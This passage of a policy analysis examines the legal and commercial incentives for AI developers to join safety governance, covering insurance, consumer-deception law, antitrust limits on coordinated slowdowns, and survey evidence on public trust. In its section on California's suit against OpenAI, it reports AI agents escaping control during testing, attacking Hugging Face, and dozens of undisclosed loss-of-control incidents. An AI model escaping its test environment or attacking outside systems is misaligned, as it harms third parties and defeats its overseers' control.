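The largest losses may be uninsurable at any price. Anthropic warned investors that its insurance might not be enough for a catastrophic AI incident and that no single insurer may have the capacity to provide enough (Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Sellers (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company has agreed to cover some other parties' losses without limit, that insurance for its directors is getting more expensive, and that its policies did not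 fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurers can therefore influence how developers handle ordinary risks, but have much less influence over the disasters that frontier safety policies are meant to prevent.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

In American consumer law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal rule, does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A voluntary promise can therefore create legal risk if the company breaks it.

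In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook settled by accepting an order about its future conduct. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order.

Statements about social responsibility can also create legal risk. In 2002 California's highest court let an activist, Marc Kasky, proceed with a lawsuit over Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike had argued that it was taking part in a public debate, but the court treated the statements as commercial speech, which has weaker legal protection. Nike settled for $1.5 million. The same argument might also fail for an AI company sued over a policy document that describes its careful testing.

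Vague promises carry less legal risk than specific ones. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected investors' claim that Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics had misled them, because such codes describe what a company hopes to be. A developer that breaks a promise to pause at a defined threshold might be liable for deception, but one that said only that it "may consider" pausing probably would not. Companies therefore have a legal reason to make the loose promises that Stelling and colleagues found in many safety frameworks.

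California has partly closed this loophole for large frontier developers. SB 53 requires them to publish a framework, follow it, and avoid materially misleading statements about how well they do so. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, which should protect honest mistakes.

### Warnings that become evidence

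A company that takes governance seriously will record its concerns, and opponents can use these records to show that it foresaw the danger. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, accusing them of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, misrepresentation and public nuisance among the claims, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Opponents in another case could use an ethics board's warning in a similar way.

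Public warnings can be used in the same way. In November, four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for endangering the public. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders at length, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning about insurance. These quotations show that the leaders took the risks seriously, but the groups will need other evidence to show that a particular safeguard was inadequate. Under this law, they also have to show that they lost money or property themselves.

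Avoiding written warnings would be a poor defence, because a company with no record of safety reviews would struggle to prove that it took any care, and its former employees could still testify. A written warning is dangerous to the company when nobody answers it. If the company promptly records what it fixed and why it considered any remaining problems acceptable, the same file becomes evidence that it took care.

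### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days that July. He had subpoenaed the company in late September and was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry was obeying California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

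The suit's two main claims are that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the whole community shares.

OpenAI's published safeguards are central to the first claim. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure, isolated environments. He calls these assurances misleading because, he alleges, OpenAI removed some protections during testing, missed signs that agents had already escaped and did not follow its internal policies. He also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.

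The case also concerns incomplete disclosure. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, only 27 of which it had publicly disclosed, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but OpenAI will have to explain how it chose which ones to publish.

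OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general. Bonta disputes that OpenAI has been constructive and accuses it of answering his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents.

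Arguing that every developer has this problem is a weak defence for OpenAI. The tug owners made a similar argument about radios, and other developers' problems would not make OpenAI's statements about its own monitoring true. The improvements since July are more useful to its defence, because Bonta wants a court to order changes and OpenAI can argue that it has already made some of them.

If OpenAI had never published anything about its safeguards, Bonta would have had much less basis for alleging deception. But the nuisance claim does not depend on any promise, so OpenAI would still have faced a lawsuit.

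The suit's cost depends heavily on how the court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one for each of a million misled Californians, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it tests models. The change to testing may matter most. As of early December, the court does not appear to have ruled on any of the allegations.

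### What competition law forbids rivals to agree

A developer can slow down on its own, but agreeing with a rival to slow down may violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. People and companies harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses, and the government can prosecute the worst cases as crimes.

Courts usually condemn outright agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements by a "rule of reason". The plaintiff shows that the agreement harms competition, the companies respond with its benefits to competition, and the plaintiff can then argue that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, identifies limits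 on output, division of markets and exchange of sensitive information as the main dangers when AI labs work together.

A safety motive does not by itself protect AI developers from antitrust liability when they cooperate. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act does not let companies defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers would do better to argue that their cooperation improves competition. For example, a shared test for dangerous capabilities lets customers compare models on safety.

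Regulators fear agreements that cap how much each company will do, as two cases about car pollution show. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. An agreement that sets a minimum is much easier to defend, since any member can still do more.

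| What rival developers agree to do | Likely view of an American court |
|---|---|
| Delay all their new models by six months | High risk, as it limits output |
| Leave medical AI to one company and legal AI to another | Almost certainly illegal |
| Use a common safety test, with each company deciding what to do about the result | Probably lawful |
| Warn one another about jailbreaks | Probably lawful if they share nothing commercial |
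| Ask Congress together for a law that slows everyone down | Protected as petitioning the government |

### Standards, shared information and sensible precautions

Courts usually accept industry standards, but they look at who wrote them and whom they exclude. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with people recruited to vote against plastic pipe. The manufacturers said plastic was a fire hazard, and some may have believed it, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they could be liable. If the three companies planning SAFA wrote a rule that only closed models could meet, such as a duty to monitor every user, open-model developers could bring a similar case.

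A 2004 law gives some antitrust protection to standards bodies that notify the government of their work. They are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages, and courts must judge their conduct under the rule of reason. But the law covers only bodies with open procedures, balanced interests and a right of appeal. A body controlled by three competitors might not qualify, which is another reason for SAFA to admit outsiders early.

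When competitors exchange information, courts consider what they share, how recent and specific it is, and who sees it. The American Action Forum, a think tank, points to the government's recent settlement with Agri Stats, which allegedly helped meat producers raise prices and cut output by circulating sensitive data among them. Sharing a description of a jailbreak carries less risk, because a rival can use it to fix a fault but not to set a price. Sharing planned launch dates carries more. If four developers knew that none of the others would release a model before June, each could slow down, and customers would wait longer.

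To lower their legal risk, companies should keep prices, launch dates, customers and spending plans out of the discussion, send safety engineers instead of sales staff, and have a lawyer approve the agenda. An independent body can collect sensitive figures and share only the totals. Each company should then decide alone how to respond, and record its reasons. The Frontier Model Forum's limits on the use of shared information fit this advice well.

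Comments to the competition agencies suggest which collaborations a formal safe harbour could cover. CEI, a free-market think tank, quotes the antitrust scholar Alden Abbott's list of features that should disqualify a collaboration, including agreements on price or output, unjustified exclusion of rivals and the exchange of sensitive information that the project does not need. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, wants the agencies to restore a general safe harbour for groups with no more than 20% of a market. This would do little for the Forum, whose six members together almost certainly have more than 20% of the market for frontier models. It would help them more if the agencies treated open, non-discriminatory safety standards favourably, as ICLE also requests.

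### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes Grok. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development and want to represent other subscribers across the country.

The plaintiffs' evidence is mostly public. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each responded favourably the same day (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

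The plaintiffs face two large obstacles. Leaders who praise the same essay have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and American courts dismiss cases that show similar behaviour but no plausible evidence of an agreement. The plaintiffs must also show a loss, which is difficult if development never slowed down. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before.

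Even so, the case shows why company lawyers worry. If 20 million subscribers each paid $240 a year, and a court found that an illegal slowdown had cut the value of a subscription by 5%, the loss would be $12 each, or $240 million in total. Tripled damages would be $720 million, and any one of the four companies could have to pay the whole amount.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. This fits a long-standing rule that competitors may lobby the government together, even for a law that would restrict competition. Lobbying for a slowdown therefore carries much less legal risk than agreeing with competitors to slow down. The case was at an early stage when last reported, and no ruling appears to be public as of early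 December.

### Do safety talks need a waiver?

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had already tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill.

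Amodei's worry has some basis. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' fears about competition law as a central reason they don't cooperate more. Those fears grew in December 2024, when the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies asked for views on new guidance in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). They were still revising the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

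Sceptics think the companies want more than permission to talk about safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). A company could consistently ask for both if it wanted a binding law and permission to coordinate until that law arrived. But leading developers would also profit from a slowdown that let them spend less on new models while charging the same prices.

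The disagreement is partly about what the companies want to discuss. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This seems right for shared tests and warnings about flaws. But Altman's confidence would be misplaced if he meant that companies could agree to a joint pause without legal protection.

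In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities needs special protection. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, thought agencies should not weigh safety against lost competition at all. At least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber chose the panel and published neither names nor totals, so its survey gives a good idea of the arguments but not of how widely experts hold them.

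Several experts suggested that companies ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would challenge a planned project. This is a cheap and sensible first step for SAFA, but the letter does not bind private plaintiffs, so subscribers could still sue. Full protection would require an act of Congress or, as Thomas suggested, a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. Trump's signature on the September 2026 accord does not provide that protection, though the accord's audits and board committees pose little legal risk because they do not limit what any company may sell.

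### Which kinds of participation help, and where

| Kind of participation | Where it lowers risk | Where it adds risk |
|---|---|---|
| Following the EU code | EU, in dealings with the AI Office | EU, if a signatory does not do what it signed |
| Following independent safety standards | US negligence cases; Texas and Ohio in limited situations | Few places, unless the company claims to follow them and does not |
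| Publishing a specific safety framework | California, where large developers must have one | Most US states, if the company breaks it |
| Sharing warnings with rivals | US negligence cases, if the company acts on them | US negligence cases, if it ignores them |
| Agreeing with rivals to slow down | Nowhere without legal protection | US and EU competition law |

Signing the EU code is the form of participation most likely to lower a company's legal risk, because a regulator that can impose large fines has accepted the code as a way to comply. In the United States, the legal benefit comes from what a company does, and merely joining the Forum or the Business Council helps very little in court.

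Where publishing is optional, the American rules also inadvertently let a company lower its risk of a deception claim by promising less, even if its conduct stays the same. California's law handles this better because it requires large developers to publish a framework, which they can then reduce their risk mainly by following. But they can still choose undemanding promises, so the law encourages honesty more reliably than caution.

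## Does governance win customers' trust, and does trust pay?

Developers may also take part in governance hoping to win customers. This works only if people distrust AI companies, visible safeguards reduce that distrust, people buy or use more of a product they trust, and the extra sales cover the cost of the safeguards. Surveys provide good evidence that people distrust AI companies, at least in richer countries, and experiments suggest that some safeguards raise trust a little. The evidence that trust raises sales is much weaker.

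### How far people distrust AI companies

For *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The full answers, which Pew Research Center (2026) published separately, show that 38% had "not too much" confidence and 21% had none, a total of 59%. Only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit. A larger share, 67%, doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

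Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. The overall figure was 21% in 2023, according to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly*. Gallup asked about businesses in general, so people may have been thinking of their bank or employer instead of AI developers such as OpenAI or Google.

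AI developers face much less distrust in emerging economies, such as India and Nigeria, than in advanced ones, such as Britain and the United States. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne ran it with funding from the consultancy KPMG. In advanced economies, 30% of people had high confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's best interests, and 36% had low confidence. In emerging economies, 55% had high confidence and 16% had low confidence.

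### Whom people want to regulate AI

The answer depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question. Gillespie and colleagues let people endorse as many kinds of regulation as they liked, as did a Gallup poll that Vigers and Lall describe in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. The RAND Corporation study *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) allowed only one answer. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed people pairs of invented policies with randomly varied features and asked which they preferred.

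| Survey | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | More than 48,000 in 47 countries | Who should regulate AI? | International law 76%, government and industry together 71%, government 69%, industry 65%, a new independent regulator 64% |
| Vigers and Lall | US adults | Who should write the rules? | Government 54%, companies together 53%, each company for itself 16% |
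| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults | Whom would you trust most to manage and operate advanced AI? | Partnerships between countries, or between government and companies, were the most popular named options |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | 14,239 in seven countries | Which of these two policies do you prefer? | Government control beat company control by about 3 percentage points |

Public regulation seems to earn somewhat more trust than self-regulation, but the difference is small and varies between countries. Lundgren and Tallberg found a preference for government in China, Germany, Britain and the United States, no clear preference in India or South Africa, and a slight preference for companies in Brazil. Across the seven countries together, putting safety ahead of innovation made people 12 points more likely to choose a policy, about four times the effect of putting the government in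 charge. In China, however, people showed no statistically significant preference for safety.

The kind of self-regulation also matters. Americans in the Gallup poll were about as willing to let companies write shared rules as to let the government write them, but few would let each company write its own. This is more encouraging for the Frontier Model Forum or SAFA than for a developer relying on its own safety framework. In the same poll, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 37% wanted each company to do it. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, but the results do not obviously favour the industry.

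British opinion looks firmer. TechRound, a technology news site, reported polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 89% of people supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Respondents did not have to choose between a regulator and anything else, so the figure probably overstates how strongly they feel.

Many Americans want the government to regulate AI, but two-thirds doubt that it can do so well. A new law might therefore reassure fewer people than the demand for it suggests.

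### Do visible safeguards raise trust?

Gillespie and colleagues found that the best predictor of trust in AI was a combination of believing that current safeguards are adequate and having confidence in the institutions that use AI. But 83% of people knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, so most people can hardly have been judging the law. People who already like AI may assume that somebody is regulating it. Experiments are more informative because the researchers decide which safeguard each person sees.

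In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch (2023) told 404 people in Britain that an organisation would certify AI systems against international principles, varying only the certifier between groups. Average approval on a seven-point scale was 4.79 for the government, 4.47 for a non-governmental organisation, 4.19 for a commercial auditor and 4.17 for companies certifying themselves. The government's lead over the last two was statistically significant overall, but it came from health and public safety. In finance and social services, people did not clearly prefer any certifier.

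The September 2026 accord relies on outside auditors, who may find faults that a company would miss or hide. But the tiny gap between commercial auditors and self-certification in this experiment suggests that the public will give a company little extra credit for hiring an auditor.

The Melbourne study supports the same conclusion. Respondents said whether each of eight safeguards would make them more willing to trust an AI system. The right to keep their data out of the system ranked highest, at 86%, and checks by an independent third party ranked lowest, at 74%. Few people have reason to say that a safeguard would not help, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages. KPMG, an auditing firm that also sells advice on responsible AI, would gain if companies believed that such safeguards win trust. However, the university team did the research independently, and an auditing firm probably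 would not have wanted outside checks to rank last.

Openness may matter more than who writes the rules. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, had 600 people in Singapore grade short descriptions of invented companies. They compared each feature with its weakest version:

- Fully explaining how the technology works raised a company's grade by 1.8 points.
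- Considering its benefits to society and listening to customers raised the grade by 1.5 points.
- Following international standards instead of internal ones raised it by 0.6 points, and following national standards by 0.5.
- Technology that could handle many complex situations raised it by only 0.1 points.

The result for standards supports outside rules over a company's own code, though the effect was modest. The result for transparency probably overstates how much trust real companies would gain, because the invented companies had nothing embarrassing to explain. A developer that discloses eighty escapes by its AI agents may lose trust, at least for a while.

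Yoganathan, Osburg and Janakiraman (2025), in *Lending Legitimacy to Corporate Digital Responsibility*, came closer to measuring what customers do. People used a working customer-service chatbot, and those who were more worried about AI were less willing to share their data with it. A message that the service complied with the EU AI Act weakened this effect. The researchers advise companies to build government rules into their responsible-AI programmes instead of presenting those programmes purely as self-regulation. In a separate part of the study, people preferred government regulation more strongly in countries where regulators work well, which may help explain why support for it varies so much.

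None of these experiments appears to have tested Forum membership, a seat on UNESCO's Business Council or an ethics board by name. Most customers have probably never heard of the Forum or the Council, so membership alone cannot reassure them. A company could advertise its membership, but *Trust in AI* (2024), a research review, warns that people may trust a company less if they suspect it of ethics washing.

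### Why people use AI they do not trust

More than a billion people use AI, but many of them tell pollsters that they do not trust it or the companies behind it. In Pew's surveys, the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though a change in the question may explain part of the rise. Over the same period, the share with little or no confidence in AI companies stayed at 59%.

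People can doubt that a company is responsible and still use its chatbot because they expect it to fix a spreadsheet. Gillespie and colleagues found that people trusted AI's technical ability more than its safety or its effect on society. Many uses also seem fairly safe. In Pew's 2026 survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, but only 20% used them for medical advice and 10% for emotional support. Some use is barely a choice, since search engines now place AI summaries above their results, and 60% of adults read them.

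In the Melbourne study, employees who trusted AI at work more also tended to use it more often, with a correlation of 0.46 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). It is hard to tell whether trust leads people to use AI more or whether they come to trust a tool after it saves them time. Changes over time suggest that trust is not the main reason use has grown, and the arrival of ChatGPT is a better explanation. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while average trust fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale.

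The reasons non-users give also suggest a limit to how many users trust could add. In the full 2024 sample, 27% of employees never used AI at work. Of these, 58% said it was not useful or necessary for their job, and only 12% (about 3% of all employees) said they did not trust it. Trust could still affect what people use AI for, since someone who asks a chatbot to tidy an email may refuse to show it a contract. But a developer hoping for many new users would probably do better by making its product more useful.

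### What customers do after a scandal or a principled stand

Facebook's experience suggests that customers may not punish irresponsible companies. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Facebook's shares fell by about 18% in less than two weeks, but recovered by mid-May. Its daily users rose from 1.40 billion at the end of 2017 to 1.52 billion at the end of 2018.

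Chatbot companies may be more likely than Facebook was to lose users who stop trusting them. Leaving Facebook meant losing touch with friends who stayed, but a ChatGPT user can switch to Gemini in a minute. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 could provide a better test if someone compared how many business customers left OpenAI in the following months with how many left its rivals.

Consumers do not seem to reward principled stands much either. Anthropic has asked for regulation more insistently than its rivals, but only 6% of American adults told Pew in February 2026 they used Claude, compared with 14% for Meta AI and 44% for ChatGPT. The comparison is crude, because Meta puts its chatbot inside apps people already use, and ChatGPT had a head start. Anthropic also sells heavily to businesses, which Pew did not survey.

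Business buyers have better reasons than consumers to care about governance. A bank that uses a faulty model may have to compensate its customers and answer to its regulator, and it can pay specialists to read an audit report. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that independent audits help such buyers by checking sellers' claims about themselves. The argument is plausible, but it is about how markets should work and does not measure how many contracts audits have won.

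Share prices would be a poor guide to whether trust pays. Researchers can compare a company's shares with the rest of the market on the day it joins a governance body and treat any unusual movement as the value investors place on joining. But a few extra chatbot subscriptions would barely affect the value of Google or Microsoft, which earn most of their money elsewhere. Anthropic would be a better subject once its shares have traded for a while.

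### Would the extra sales cover the cost?

Suppose a developer has 10 million subscribers who each pay $240 a year, half of it profit, and is considering an outside audit programme that would cost $30 million a year. At $120 of profit per subscriber, the programme pays for itself if it attracts or keeps 250,000 people, or 2.5% of the total. A survey in which 74% of people say that audits would make them more willing to trust AI does not show whether 2.5% would change what they buy.

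Large contracts could make the decision much easier. If three banks would each sign a $20 million annual contract only with an audited developer, and half of that revenue is again profit, those contracts alone would cover the cost, even if public opinion did not change.

The advantage a company gains from governance shrinks once competitors do the same. If all six signatories of the September 2026 accord hire auditors, none can use its audit to win customers from the other five. They would gain only if audits persuaded people to use AI more, and companies that hadn't paid for an audit would share that benefit. Governance can also reduce sales. According to Eric Horvitz, Microsoft turned down significant business on its ethics committee's advice.

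Labels that grade products could let careful companies keep more of the benefit. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. Better grades made people trust the products more, say they were more likely to use them and put a higher monetary value on them, but did not improve their opinion of the brand. Participants did not have to spend any money in the study.

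People rated products without a label about the same as those with a middling grade, so in a voluntary scheme, a developer that expects a bad grade can stay out and still look average. A compulsory label would remove that option, which is another way a public rule could reward careful companies better than a voluntary scheme.

### Trust is not the same as trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a product or company, and trustworthiness is whether it deserves that reliance. The experiments measure only trust, and they show how easily it can differ from trustworthiness. The products Pfeuffer used did not exist, so people were responding only to the label. In Singapore, the capabilities of a company's technology hardly affected its grade.

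Calling AI "trustworthy" can change some of people's opinions of it. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Those who read about "trustworthy" AI thought the technology was easier to use and more benevolent, but they did not judge specific driving situations differently.

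A governance body that raises trust without improving safety can leave customers worse off. For example, if a medical chatbot gives harmful answers to 5% of questions and people accept 20% of its answers without checking, they will accept about 10 harmful answers per 1,000 questions. If a new certificate persuades them to accept 30% of answers unchecked, that number rises to about 15. If the certifier also makes the company halve its rate of harmful answers, the number falls to about 7.5, even though people check less.

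OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, summarises an experiment in which people trusted certified AI about 11% more than uncertified AI and were about 5% less vigilant before using it. This is only weak evidence that certificates make people careless, because the summary is second-hand and the vendor has an interest in the subject. Carelessness is already common without certificates. In the Melbourne study, two-thirds of employees who used AI at work admitted relying on its answers without evaluating them, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of it.

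A developer that wants only to look safe will buy whichever safeguard reassures people most cheaply, much as companies in the UN Global Compact took visible steps and avoided expensive ones. Customers can discourage this only if they can tell which safeguards are demanding, and most people have neither the time nor the expertise to do so. Publishing failed audits would help, because customers have little reason to trust a company that was passed by an auditor that has never failed anyone.
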